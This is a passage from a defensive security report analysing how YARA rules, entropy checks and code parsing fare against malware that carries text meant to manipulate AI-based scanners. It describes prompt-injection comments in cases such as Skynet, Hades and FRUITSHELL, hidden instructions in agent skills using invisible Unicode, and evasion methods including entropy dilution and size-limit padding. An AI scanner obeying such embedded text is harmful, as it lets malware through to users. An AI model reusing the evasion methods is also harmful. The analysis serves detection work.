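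XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, recognised Gaslight after an update in early June. Apple's rule matches only the file's hash, so it identifies that exact copy with almost no risk of a false alarm, but changing even one character in the embedded text would defeat it.

### What first flagged the known cases

If conventional methods still work, they should have found at least some of the malware that contains text aimed at AI scanners. The published evidence on this is patchy, because most accounts describe how researchers analysed a file but not what brought it to their attention.

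| Case | Earliest detection reported | Kind of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet | Check Point Research analysed an anonymous upload to VirusTotal | People; first alert not stated |
| eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, version 1.1.6 | OpenSSF's Package Analysis | Sandbox |
| eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, version 1.2.1 | Koi Security's "AI risk engine" | AI scanner |
| Hades | Socket's researchers, with its AI scanner credited for analysing one package | People and an AI scanner; first alert not stated |
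| Gaslight | Apple's XProtect | Rule matching the file's hash |
| GuardBreaker | ESET's researchers spotted the script | People; first alert not stated |

A conventional method clearly came first in two cases, the Gaslight backdoor and the older version of the npm package. Even these cases only weakly support Socket's statement. Apple must have learned about Gaslight some other way before it could write a rule for the file's hash, and SentinelLABS does not say how. Koi Security does not say whether version 1.1.6 of the npm package already contained the text, so the sandbox may have caught a file without it.

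Koi Security had trained its engine to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools, and the engine flagged version 1.2.1 of the package because of the text, which was in an unused string.

GuardBreaker has a longer history than the table shows. Help Net Security notes that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, had already documented the infection chain in a July advisory. Defenders may therefore have found the attack before anyone paid attention to the comment.

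For Hades, Socket credits its AI scanner with the analysis of langchain-core-mcp, so there is no evidence that conventional rules alone caught the malware. But this was the package that came without `_index.js`, the file with the text at the top. The scanner recognised a malicious Python hook, but that doesn't show it would have been unaffected by the text.

Cohen provides the best support for premise 4 in this malware family. In the related npm sample, the signals that exposed the malware "needed no model at all". The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe a program's data and don't need to run anything, yet it had a script that ran on installation. It also called `eval` on an obfuscated string and depended on Bun for no apparent reason.

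Cohen does not report how often these signals occur in harmless packages. Guo and colleagues note that popular tools such as husky and prisma also run scripts when installed. The script in Cohen's sample was suspicious because it didn't fit the package's stated purpose, and it is harder to write a fixed rule for that mismatch than for the presence of a script.

Socket's report also describes ways Hades could get past conventional checks. A rule that requires the loader and `_index.js` to be in the same package would miss langchain-core-mcp. A scanner that reads only Python source would miss the trigger in the bioinformatics packages because it is in a compiled library.

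### What language models add

Security companies have added language models to their scanners mainly because of these gaps. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues explain that rules and program analysis have worked well but are limited against attackers who adapt. The industry therefore increasingly uses models alongside these methods, often at the end of the pipeline.

A model's main advantage is that it can judge what code is for. IntelGuard uses a model to check whether a package's behaviour matches its stated purpose, and gives the model similar examples from a collection based on more than 8,000 threat reports. In the study by Guo and colleagues, IntelGuard caught more malware than GuardDog and produced fewer false positives. Its catch rate also stayed above 91% in every period from 2021 onward, while those of several detectors trained on older malware fell sharply.

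How a scanner uses its model greatly affects how much malware it catches. SocketAI and IntelGuard both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, but SocketAI caught less than half as much. It had no examples to compare the code with, read at most 20 files per package, and told the model to challenge its own earlier findings, which often led it to reverse a correct verdict. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from a published description, so the result may not reflect Socket's commercial scanner.

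Models can also filter out false alarms from broad rules. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* passed OSSGadget's alerts to a model along with examples of harmful and harmless behaviour. False positives fell from 2,000 to 192, while the catch rate fell only slightly, from 88.4% to 87.6%.

The evidence on obfuscated code is more mixed. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could recover a password from a small compiled program without running it. The test produced usable results for 20 versions of the program, protected with different combinations of obfuscation. Claude solved eight, including four of the six with a single kind of obfuscation, but none of the seven with the heaviest combinations. Its successes cost $2.39 on average and its failures $4.83. Newer models would probably solve more, and a scanner can often recognise malware without recovering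 every detail. But these prices would be hard to afford for every file in a pipeline that handles thousands a day.

A model may also treat obfuscation itself as proof of malice. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* tested GPT-4.1 on obfuscated packages without giving it any examples, and the model wrongly flagged 637 of about 1,000 harmless ones. It missed very little malware, but only because it flagged most of the packages.

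Conventional tools are also much faster. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package in the npm study, compared with 146 seconds for SocketAI. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Help Net Security that some conventional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than trying to solve every problem with complex models.

There is nevertheless a good case for relying mainly on language models. Harmful and harmless programs use the same functions, so a scanner eventually has to judge what a program is for, and models do this better than rules. They can recognise malware that has no signature yet, as they apparently did with FRUITSHELL before the comment was added. In the npm study, IntelGuard beat every conventional tool on overall balance using a small model from 2025, and much stronger models are now available. Many models also reject crude attempts to manipulate them, and Elastic's researchers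 failed to mislead Claude Opus 4.6 with hidden text in some of their own test programs.

The weak point in this case is that IntelGuard's catch rate measures D(file). None of the eight evasion techniques in the npm study uses text aimed at a model, and an attacker can add such text with almost no effort. IntelGuard's lead over GuardDog is also small. If the text made IntelGuard miss 4.2% of the malware it now catches and left GuardDog unaffected, the two would have the same catch rate. Nobody has published a test of IntelGuard against such text, but the best techniques in Fetterman's tests at Talos helped the attacker in about 35% of runs.

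## YARA rules and other signatures

Socket lists YARA rules first among the methods that still work on the Hades file. They are also the easiest to check, because the programs that apply them follow published documentation, so anyone with a rule and the added text can work out whether the text changes the result. Many rules give the same result with or without the text, but some features of rules and scanners create exceptions.

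### How a YARA rule works

A YARA rule consists mainly of a list of patterns and a condition. *Writing Your First YARA Rule*, by the security company Stairwell, explains that a rule can also carry notes, such as its author's name, but that these don't affect matching. Analysts write YARA rules to describe malware families, and public code repositories hold millions of these rules. VirusTotal maintains YARA-X, a newer version of the original YARA program.

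A pattern can be a piece of text, a sequence of bytes or a regular expression, which is a formula that describes many similar strings. YARA searches the raw bytes of the file for these patterns. It does not distinguish between code, comments and stored data, so a pattern matches a word in a comment just as it matches the same word in a command.

A file matches a YARA rule if the rule's condition is true. According to VirusTotal's *Rule conditions*, part of the YARA-X documentation, a pattern's name in the condition counts as true if the pattern occurs anywhere in the file and false otherwise. A condition can combine several patterns. For example, `2 of ($a, $b, $c)` is true if at least two of the three occur. A condition can also use the number of matches, their positions and the size of the file.

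### A rule for the Hades file

Socket describes three features of Hades that suit a YARA rule: the `try` block around `eval`, the long array of character codes and the download of Bun. The rule below is an illustration and would need testing on a large set of harmless files before anyone relied on it.

```
rule Hades_style_features
{
    strings:
        $eval  = /try\s*\{\s*eval\s*\(/
        $codes = /\[\d[0-9, ]{400}/
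        $bun   = "oven-sh/bun/releases/download"
        $index = "_index.js"
    condition:
        ($eval and $codes) or ($bun and $index)
}
```

The pattern `$eval` matches `try{eval(` with or without spaces. `$codes` matches an opening square bracket and a digit, followed by 400 characters that are all digits, commas or spaces, which is enough for about a hundred character codes. `$bun` is part of the web address from which the malware downloads Bun, and `$index` is the payload's file name.

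The condition has two halves because YARA examines one file at a time and the features are in different files. The startup hook that Socket found in langchain-core-mcp contains the download address and the payload's name. In `_index.js`, the code that downloads Bun is encrypted, so the address doesn't appear in the raw bytes. A rule that required all three features in one file would match neither file. The scanner also has to unpack the Python wheel first, because a wheel is a compressed archive.

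Without its opening comment, `_index.js` contains both `$eval` and `$codes`, so the first half of the condition is true and the file matches. The 99-line comment moves the matching text further into the file but doesn't change it. The condition depends only on whether the patterns occur, so the file still matches.

The same reasoning applies to a whole class of rules. Let P(file) be the set of a rule's patterns that occur in a file. If the patterns aren't tied to a position, text added before or after the code can put more patterns into the set but can't remove any:

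P(file) ⊆ P(file + text)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If the condition uses only `and`, `or` and "at least N of", finding more patterns can't change it from true to false. Socket's claim therefore holds for these rules, because a rule that matched a file before the text was added will still match it afterwards, whatever the text's content or language.

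The reasoning fails if the text falls within code that a pattern is meant to match. JavaScript allows comments between most parts of a statement, so a comment between `try{` and `eval(` would stop `$eval` from matching, and comments scattered through the array could do the same to `$codes`. In the copy of the Hades file that Raj measured, the comment is entirely above the code.

The rule also has weaknesses unrelated to added text. It recognises the wrapping around the credential stealer, so it would miss the same stealer in a different wrapping and might flag a harmless program in a similar one. Nobody could have written the rule before someone found and studied Hades.

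### When added text changes the result

The documentation for YARA and YARA-X describes several features that can make a scanner miss a file after an attacker adds text.

| Feature | Example | How added text can prevent a match |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | `hash.md5(0, filesize) == "..."` | Any added byte changes the hash |
| Fixed position | `$a at 100` | Text before the pattern moves it |
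| Range of positions | `$a in (0..100)` | Text pushes the pattern out of the range |
| Maximum file size | `filesize < 2MB` | Text takes the file over the limit |
| Excluded string | `not $fp1` | Text contains the excluded string |
| Exact count | `#a == 6` | Text contains another copy of the pattern |
| Scanner's size limit | `--skip-larger` | The scanner skips the whole file |
| Scanner's time limit | `--timeout` | The scan stops before it finishes |

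Hashes are the most fragile signatures. The form in the table comes from xbpt's *yara cheatsheet* and covers the whole file. Zscaler listed two different hashes for `_index.js`, so a rule based on one copy would miss the other.

Rules that check where a pattern appears in a file are riskier for scripts than for compiled programs. Many rules for Windows malware check that the first two bytes are "MZ", the marker that starts every Windows program. This check is safe because putting text in front of the marker would stop the program from working. But a JavaScript file can start with anything, and a comment at the top moves all the code below it. Position checks are still useful, and Nextron Systems' *How to Write Simple but Sound Yara Rules* (2015) calls them one of YARA's most underestimated features. Some also work when a comment is added at the top, such as a search of the last 500 bytes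 or a check that two patterns are a certain distance apart.

Size limits are common too. Nextron Systems recommends them when the patterns alone aren't specific enough, for example a range of 200 to 600 kilobytes. Stairwell's sample rule, dated August 2026, has a limit of 2 megabytes. The 3.5 kilobytes of text in Gaslight would take a file past a limit only if the file was already within 3.5 kilobytes of it, but the bulk text that attackers use to fill a model's context window could take a file well past it.

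The Hades file is about 5.1 megabytes in YARA's units. A rule with a 2-megabyte file-size limit would miss it with or without the comment. If the limit were 6 megabytes, the attacker would have to add more than 900,000 bytes to escape the rule.

The scanner's own limits are more serious because they disable every rule at once. VirusTotal's *Commands* lists a YARA-X option that skips files above a chosen size and another that aborts a scan after a chosen number of seconds. The original YARA has both options, but applies the size limit only when scanning a directory. THOR, a scanner sold by Nextron Systems, also skips files above a maximum size, according to the company's *Command Line Options*. An operator who sees only a list of matches cannot tell a skipped file from a clean one.

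According to its documentation, YARA-X also stops recording matches for a pattern once their number reaches a limit, so `#a > 100` is always false if the limit is 100 or lower. Copies of the pattern in a long comment could hit that limit before the scan reaches the code.

Text in a file can stop a YARA rule from matching if the rule has excluded strings, which rule writers add to prevent known false positives. Nextron Systems' guide gives the example "McAfeeSig", which presumably marks files belonging to McAfee's antivirus software. Such files can contain pieces of malware that the software needs for comparison. But if a rule excludes every file with that string, an attacker can stop it from matching by putting the string in a comment. An unverified claim about the file's origin then prevents detection, much as it might with a language model. Rule writers can avoid this by basing the exclusion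 on something harder to fake, such as a valid digital signature.

### The ten files that Windows Defender lost

Windows Defender's ten lost detections in the experiment by Choi and colleagues are the main evidence that content that never runs can defeat conventional detection. The researchers put their false story in a new section of each file, sections being the named blocks that make up a Windows program. Windows loads this section as read-only data and never executes it.

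They also changed the timestamps, version details and file size to fit the story, but not the code, the list of imported system functions or the point where the program starts. The malware should therefore have behaved as before, although the researchers did not run the altered files to confirm this.

Losing 10 of 39 detections is a 25.6% loss rate, but with so few files, the rate for similar malware could plausibly be between about 15% and 41%.

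Choi and colleagues call this a side observation. Their explanation, that the alterations disturbed the file features Defender matches, is very likely right, but the experiment can't show which alteration mattered. The wording could have mattered even if it didn't persuade an AI model. The story borrowed the identity of a real security product, and if Defender has exclusions like the one for "McAfeeSig", the product's name might have triggered one. Comparing these files with some that had a section of meaningless bytes, and with others that had only new timestamps, would help separate these explanations.

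The researchers did not test plain comments in scripts, so the result is only weak evidence about them. Several of the changes in the experiment have no equivalent in a script, which has no sections, build timestamp or table of imported functions. A comment does change a script's hash, its size and the position of the code below it. If Defender missed the ten files because of their size or layout, a comment might have a similar effect on some signatures, but the result is irrelevant to comments if the timestamps were the cause.

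### Rules that look for the text itself

Defenders can also treat text aimed at AI models as a clue and write rules to find it. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the toolkit Talos uses to hunt for, classify and track malware that involves AI. One of its categories is malware containing text meant to influence automated analysis, and Talos searches for such text. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect this text because it must be in plain language.

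The best case for this approach is FRUITSHELL's comment, which at least four actors copied into nine unrelated scripts. The scripts differed widely in complexity, and one belonged to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL. A rule containing one line of the comment would match FRUITSHELL and all nine scripts, whereas a rule based on FRUITSHELL's code, such as its variable names `$apple` and `$banana`, would probably miss the other nine.

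However, the nine scripts are exact copies, so they don't show how many other attackers have reworded the comment. Fetterman also infers too quickly that a rule can recognise text because it can read it, since a YARA rule finds only the wording that the rule's author anticipated.

The known cases have little wording in common. Skynet contains an instruction for the model to ignore its earlier instructions, while eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 contains one for the model to forget everything it knows. The comment in the GuardBreaker script is a request for help with building a nuclear weapon, and such a request need not mention AI, scanners or malware. A rule for FRUITSHELL's exact comment would match none of these three.

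A rule that matches an English phrase also misses translations of it. The Workers script that prompted Cloudflare's experiment contained comments in several languages. Its thousands of repetitions would be easy to find by counting, and heavy repetition also made most of Cloudflare's models more likely to treat code as suspicious. A single translated sentence gives a rule much less to match. Rule writers can add translations, but they then have a longer list to maintain and more phrases that might appear in harmless files.

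Cover stories are even harder to catch with rules. Choi and colleagues' story contains no commands and is written like a real product's release notes, so a rule that matched its product names and descriptions would also match the genuine product. A more promising rule would compare the story with other evidence. Choi and colleagues recommend checking a file's digital signature against the company named in its text. If the text attributes a program to a large security company but the program lacks that company's signature, the program is suspicious, however the text is worded. They also suggest looking for contradictory details, unusual padding and passages that justify the file's behaviour.

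### Text in plain view and hidden text

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to learn a task. In *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), VirusTotal reports that it judged 6,637 of 35,878 skills malicious. About 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code, and their harmful part was instructions in ordinary language.

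Most of these instructions are meant for the agent that uses the skill, not for a scanner. But rule writers have the same difficulty with them as with text aimed at AI scanners, because they must distinguish harmful language from harmless language.

Only 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4%, hid their instructions:

| Method | Skills | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 78 to 825 blank lines before the instruction | 56 | A reader may stop where the file appears to end |
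| HTML comments | 28 | GitHub and similar sites don't display them |
| Invisible Unicode characters | 6 | Most editors show nothing, or show normal text |

These are minimum figures, because VirusTotal counted a skill only if the hidden part was the instruction it had flagged as malicious.

The six skills with invisible characters are exceptions to Fetterman's claim that the text must be in plain language. One had a seemingly empty line containing 182 characters from a Unicode block that mirrors the ordinary alphabet. Most programs don't display these characters, but several language models can read them. Another skill had 79 invisible spaces between the words of a normal-looking paragraph. A rule for a phrase such as "environment variables" would not match that paragraph, because extra bytes separated the words.

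VirusTotal recommends removing or decoding invisible characters and collapsing long runs of blank lines before applying rules or sending the file to a model. This makes the text searchable again but changes the file's hash, its size and the position of every later pattern, so a scanner should check the original file as well as the cleaned copy. The invisible characters are also a useful clue, though some have legitimate uses in emoji and in languages such as Persian.

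One of the six skills also contained text actually aimed at an AI model. It was described as a tool for checking an agent's memory for hidden instructions, but its own headings and introduction contained an instruction encoded in 888 invisible characters. A simple rule could have found its last line, a visible English message to automated reviewers that the skill had passed an audit and should be approved.

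### False positives

The larger problem is that harmless files contain the same kinds of phrases. Some malicious skills tell the agent to keep quiet about its actions or to store instructions in its memory files. VirusTotal gives no count of these because words such as "silently" and references to memory files also appear in legitimate skills, and simple rules could not reliably separate the two. Software projects also include files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, whose purpose is to instruct coding agents.

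Two scans by Workloft, a company that runs its own AI agents, show how often this can happen. Both used SkillSpector, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, with its optional language model switched off. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (2026), Churchill reports that the scanner flagged 39 of 53 skills and advised against installing 15 of them. Almost all of the 15 were official plugins from the companies that make the agents.

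*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes the second scan, which covered 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. SkillSpector produced 276 findings that it rated high or critical, not counting 5,174 repeats of a single rule on bundled npm packages. None of the 276 was malicious, and 269 (97.5%) were false positives. These included documentation, test files and skills that quoted a well-known injection phrase to tell the agent not to obey it. The scanner also flagged Workloft's own security tools because they contained the patterns they were meant to block. However, it blocked nine of the ten deliberately bad skills that Workloft planted.

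SkillSpector checks for many kinds of threat, so only some of the 269 false positives concern text aimed at a model. Workloft's collection is also small. But any file about an attack is likely to quote it. For example, a rule for FRUITSHELL's comment would also match a saved copy of Fetterman's article, which prints the comment in full.

A rule writer can reduce these errors by requiring both a suspicious phrase and a suspicious feature of the code. This helps most when neither is strong evidence alone, as with an ordinary install script in a package that also contains instructions for AI scanners to ignore it. If the code features are strong enough to identify the malware, the phrase adds little, and requiring it would let an attacker evade the rule by deleting the text.

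As on package registries, false alarms matter more when malicious files are rare. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious. The share in VirusTotal's collection was 18.5%, probably in part because people submit files they already suspect. The two studies also used different methods to decide what was malicious.

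Suppose a rule matched every malicious skill and 1% of the harmless ones. In VirusTotal's collection, it would produce about 290 false alarms and 6,637 correct ones, so about 4% of its alarms would be false. In the collection that Liu and colleagues studied, it would produce about 980 false alarms and 157 correct ones, so 86% would be false.

A rule that matches the exact text of a long comment should cause few false alarms, because hardly anyone writes the same two lines by chance, but an attacker can evade it by changing a few words. Broader rules catch more rewordings but also flag more documentation and legitimate instructions. They suit a research team like Talos much better than a package registry that blocks every match, because the team can discard a harmless file after a quick look.

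## Entropy checks

An entropy check looks for the statistical traces that encryption and compression leave in any file, so it doesn't require malware to resemble something an analyst has already studied, as a YARA rule does. Text added for an AI scanner can lower a whole file's entropy score, though scanners have a good remedy for this. The Hades file is a different problem because its payload scores low even without the added text.

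### What byte entropy measures

Byte entropy is a number from 0 to 8 that measures how evenly the byte values in a piece of data are spread:

H = −Σ p(i) log2 p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of bytes that have the value i, and the sum runs over the 256 possible values. H ranges from 0, when every byte is the same, to 8, when all 256 values are equally common. If the data use only n different values, H is at most log2 n. Shuffling the bytes doesn't change H, and neither does a Caesar cipher, which only changes which letters are the common ones.

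Malware authors often use a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine to restore it in memory. Compression removes repetition and encryption makes all byte values about equally common, so packed programs tend to have high entropy. Photographs, ZIP archives and installers also have high entropy because they are compressed to save space. Web developers minify JavaScript by removing spaces and shortening names, which makes the remaining characters closer to equally common and usually raises entropy a little.

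The table gives typical values. The measurements come from *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2020). The range for source code comes from Inventive HQ's *Entropy Analyzer*, an online tool whose bands follow common practice, not a formal standard. The ceilings are calculated.

| Data | Bits per byte | Basis |
|---|---|---|
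| English text | About 4.7 | Average cited by Mantovani and colleagues |
| Source code | 3.0 to 6.0 | Inventive HQ's band |
| Machine code for PCs | 6.2, give or take 0.3 | 1,000 Windows programs measured by Mantovani and colleagues |
| Hexadecimal | At most 4.0 | 16 characters |
| Base64, which writes any data as plain text | At most 6.0 | 64 characters |
| Any text in printable ASCII | At most about 6.6 | 95 characters |
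| Encrypted data | Close to 8.0 | All 256 values about equally common |

Many tools treat an entropy score of 7.0 or more as a sign of packing. That threshold suits compiled programs, but a script written entirely in ordinary keyboard characters can't reach it, even if nearly all of it is an encrypted payload in base64.

Short strings can't score high either, because a string of n bytes contains at most n different values. A 64-byte string can't exceed 6.0 even if it is random.

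### Diluting the score

Suppose a payload consists of random bytes and scores 8.0. An attacker adds an equal amount of text made of 16 equally common characters, which scores 4.0 by itself. In the combined file, each of the 16 characters has a share of 1/32 + 1/512, or 17/512. Each of the other 240 byte values has a share of 1/512. The score is then:

H = 16 × (17/512) × log2(512/17) + 240 × (1/512) × log2(512) ≈ 2.61 + 4.22 = 6.83

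The payload is unchanged, but the file's entropy has fallen below 7.2, the threshold above which Inventive HQ's tool labels a file encrypted. Text two-thirds the size of the payload would have been enough to avoid that label. The tool would still label a file with a score of 6.83 suspicious, but slightly more text would remove that label too.

The 3.5 kilobytes of text in Gaslight could noticeably lower the entropy score of a payload of a few kilobytes, but a payload of several megabytes would need far more text for the same effect.

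The remedy is to slide a window of a few kilobytes through the file, measure the entropy at each position, and use the highest score. The added text doesn't affect the score of a window that lies entirely inside the payload. Random data score about 7.91 on average in a 2,048-byte window and 7.95 in a 4,096-byte window, slightly below the maximum of 8 because a small sample never contains every byte value equally often. In a 256-byte window the average is only about 7.2, so the threshold must depend on the window size.

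A block of text before or after the payload therefore has almost no effect on a windowed check, but filler mixed into the payload lowers the score. If every second byte is the same value and the rest are random, each window scores only about 5.0. Mantovani and colleagues found padding in 8% of the low-entropy packed malware they examined, some of it at the end of the packed code and some interleaved with it. Interleaving takes more work than placing a comment at the top of a file, since the malware has to skip the filler when it unpacks itself.

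### The price of a windowed check

*Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2025) compared whole-file and windowed entropy checks on Windows programs. It used 6,038 unpacked programs that come with Windows, 22,108 from the download site SourceForge, and 14,553 packed malware samples with low entropy.

| Check | Windows' own programs flagged | SourceForge programs flagged | Low-entropy packed malware missed |
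|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, 7.0 or more | 2.0% | 16.6% | 99.97% |
| Whole file, 6.5 or more | 19.9% | 29.6% | 71.4% |
| 2,048-byte windows, 7.0 or more | 25.3% | 42.5% | 30.6% |
| 2,048-byte windows, 6.5 or more | 46.7% | 59.4% | 9.5% |

We can infer little about malware in general from the 99.97% figure, because the samples came from a collection in which Mantovani and colleagues had kept only files that scored below 7.0. A whole-file check at 7.0 was bound to miss them. The windowed results are more informative. Windowed checks at the same threshold found about 69% of these samples, but they also flagged a quarter of the programs that Microsoft ships with Windows. Long programs contain many windows, and a single dense table or image can push one of them over the threshold. The text editor WordPad, for example, was flagged because of a table of jump addresses.

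Adding a block of text to a file barely affects a windowed entropy check, but the check produces far too many false alarms to block files by itself. It works better for choosing which files to unpack or run in a sandbox.

### Entropy as a sign of malware

The more basic problem is that high entropy shows packing, which many harmless files use and many malicious files don't. *Binary-30K* (Bommarito, 2025) measured the entropy of 8,023 malicious and 21,770 harmless files, most of them compiled programs. The median entropy was 6.42 for the malware and 5.68 for the harmless files. A threshold of 7.0 would have caught 36.9% of the malware and flagged 1.4% of the harmless files.

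That false-positive rate probably understates what most users would see. The harmless files came from Windows and Linux distributions, and Li and colleagues got a similar 2.0% for Windows' own programs. On SourceForge programs, which are closer to what people download, the same threshold flagged 16.6%. *ViPER* (2026) reports that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found the same weakness in a 2015 evaluation, where archives, self-extracting installers and media files scored as high as packed malware.

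Entropy checks have also been known for years to miss packed malware. Mantovani and colleagues collected 50,000 malicious Windows programs from 2013 to 2019, all with entropy scores below 7.0. Of the 46,295 that ran well enough to analyse, 31.5% were packed despite their low scores. Most of these used simple forms of XOR encryption, which combines each byte with a short key and barely changes the overall spread of values.

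Another 11.6% contained high-entropy code in places that a check of the program's named sections doesn't cover, such as the gap after the file header. In one family, this code made up only about 2.6% of the file, so the rest of the program diluted its entropy without any added text. Malware authors had effective ways to evade entropy checks long before they began adding text aimed at AI scanners.

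Entropy checks detect packing better when combined with other evidence. In *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that existing tools, several of which use entropy, recognised an average of 63.6% of packed programs as packed. When the researchers added rules from other tools and from unpacking software, the figure rose to at least 99%. Those rules, which check for things like odd section names and unusual starting points in the code, still only establish that a program is packed.

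### The Hades payload scores lower than English

Socket listed entropy checks among the methods that still work on Hades. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, paraphrased this as checking for randomised sections likely to hide a payload. The payload in `_index.js` is encrypted, but its visible form is not random.

Socket describes it as a large array of character codes. Neither Socket nor Raj gives an entropy measurement for the file, so the figures here are calculations from their descriptions. Decimal codes separated by commas use only 11 byte values, the ten digits and the comma. The highest possible score is therefore:

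log2(11) ≈ 3.46 bits per byte

This is well below the 4.7 of English prose. Spaces after the commas would raise the maximum to 3.58, but the file is probably too small to contain them, since the stealer's hexadecimal form would then take up about 6.8 megabytes.

The actual score is probably between 2.7 and 3.0, depending on the shift of the Caesar cipher. Commas make up about 30% of the array, and some digits are much more common than others. For instance, the hexadecimal digits 0 to 9 have the codes 48 to 57, so the array contains many fives.

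A rule that looks only for high entropy would therefore miss the Hades payload with or without the comment. Unlike the text in the dilution example, the comment raises the score slightly, because English has higher entropy than the array. If the comment made up 1% of the file, it would add at most about 0.1 bits. Sliding windows don't help either, because every window inside the array is made up of the same 11 distinct characters, and the highest-scoring window may well be in the comment.

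Measuring the Python wheel before unpacking it would produce a high score, but so would any harmless wheel, since all of them are compressed.

### What would catch it

A scanner can look for unusually low entropy, or count the distinct characters in each stretch of a file. Handwritten software rarely contains five megabytes of almost nothing but digits and commas. But harmless programs also contain long tables of numbers, such as map coordinates or the weights of a small machine-learning model, so the rule needs other evidence, such as a call to `eval` around the table. A parser can also find the table by its length.

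The scanner can also decode the array and measure the result, but a tool that stops after one round of decoding would still find nothing unusual. The first round turns the codes into characters and produces mostly hexadecimal text, which can't score above 4.0. Undoing the Caesar cipher doesn't change that score. The scanner has to convert the hexadecimal into bytes to reach the encrypted data, which should score close to 8.

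StepSecurity describes the encrypted pieces as base64, which could have an entropy of up to 6.0 after the first step. Hexadecimal fits the file's size better, since a base64 version of the same stealer would be only about 3.5 megabytes as character codes. The base64 may belong to a deeper layer.

File size is a simpler clue. In a package from the Miasma attacks, an earlier wave of the same campaign, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found that a 4.29-megabyte file had replaced an `index.js` of about 200 kilobytes. A scanner that compares each release with the previous one would detect that change without measuring entropy. In the Hades packages, the attackers added `_index.js` as a new file, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. Raj suggests searching installed Python packages for JavaScript files over a megabyte. Some packages include JavaScript for browser interfaces, contrary to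 Raj's claim that none should, but a new file of this size in a genomics library is worth inspecting.

### How package scanners use entropy

Scanners for software packages mostly measure the entropy of individual strings and names in the code, not whole files, and they don't base the verdict on a single score. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023), a study of npm and PyPI, gave a machine-learning classifier summary figures such as the highest entropy of any string in a package. *One Detector Fits All* uses similar figures for strings and identifiers (the names of variables and functions), along with many other features.

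Because these scanners measure each string separately, a comment elsewhere in the file should not change the highest score, as long as the scanner doesn't count comments as strings. But an array of numbers isn't a string in JavaScript, so a scanner that measures only strings and names could skip nearly all of the Hades payload.

According to Veracode's *Using Entropy to Identify Obfuscated Malicious Code*, the package scanner Phylum, which Veracode bought in January 2025, moderately lowers a package's score if it contains a large number of obfuscated strings, but does not treat them as proof of malice. The difference in entropy between obfuscated and plain strings can be small. In a script that stole credit card details, a hidden web address had an entropy of about 5.0, compared with 4.5 for the address in plain form.

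Veracode also measured the entropy of one paragraph of filler text in several encodings. It was 4.18 for the original text, 5.32 in Base64 and 3.09 in URL encoding, which writes characters as percent signs and hexadecimal digits. Veracode therefore suggests flagging strings with unusually low entropy as well. *Towards the Detection of Malicious Java Packages* (2022) had warned that small alphabets such as hexadecimal could make an entropy check miss malicious strings, and the Hades array uses an even smaller alphabet.

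Entropy may also be less useful for packages than it once was, because entropy checks don't detect malware written in plain, readable code. In *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022), the entropy feature had a median of 4.69 for malicious packages and 0.001 for harmless ones. Ordinary code can't score 0.001, so the feature probably measures the change from the previous release. Guo and colleagues found that npm malware has since come to look more like harmless code, and argue that attackers stopped obfuscating because so few packages were being scanned.

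## Parsing the code

A parser works out a program's grammatical structure, which helps where YARA rules and entropy checks are weak. A comment between `try{` and `eval(` can stop a text pattern from matching, but it doesn't change that structure. An array of character codes has low entropy, but a parser still recognises it as one enormous array. However, a parser needs source code that is in the package and within the scanner's size limit, and parts of the Hades packages don't meet these conditions.

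### From text to a tree

A parser first divides the source into tokens, the smallest meaningful units of the language. The JavaScript line `const rate = 0.2;` has five: `const`, `rate`, `=`, `0.2` and `;`. The parser then uses the language's grammar to arrange the tokens into an abstract syntax tree (AST). The first step discards comments because their only role in the grammar is to separate tokens.

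Here is a harmless five-line program:

```
// This program adds tax to a price.
const rate = 0.2;
const note = "This program adds tax to a price.";
const total = 50 * (1 + rate);
console.log(total);
```

A parser turns it into roughly this tree:

```
Program
  Declaration: rate
    Number 0.2
  Declaration: note
    String "This program adds tax to a price."
  Declaration: total
    Multiply
      Number 50
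      Add
        Number 1
        Variable rate
  Call: console.log
    Variable total
```

The sentence about tax appears twice in the source but only once in the tree, because the parser dropped the comment and kept the string. Neither affects the result. Some parsers save comments in a separate list for tools such as code formatters, but a rule that checks only the tree can't match text in that list.

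Apart from the line numbers that parsers attach to each part of the tree, this means that:

AST(file + comment) = AST(file)

YARA's guarantee is weaker because a comment can create new matches. A scanner that searched the syntax tree for calls to `curl` would also avoid the false alarms OSSGadget raises on comments that mention `curl`.

### Text in an unused string

The text in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 is a string, so it stays in the tree, like `note` in the example. The package assigns it to a variable named `prompt`, and Koi Security found that nothing else in the code refers to that variable. A scanner can check this automatically by listing every declared variable and looking for other uses of each. ESLint, which the package pretended to extend, includes a check for unused variables.

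An unused variable containing an English sentence is a useful but weak clue, because harmless projects also contain leftover variables and an attacker can avoid the check by using the variable once.

A parser can still read the rest of the package, because the string adds a branch to the syntax tree and leaves the branches for the data-stealing code unchanged. GuardDog, Datadog's package scanner, already had rules in 2023 for install scripts and for code that packages up `process.env`, the list of environment variables. The eslint package contained both, so these rules should give the same result with or without the text.

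### Which rules would fire on Hades

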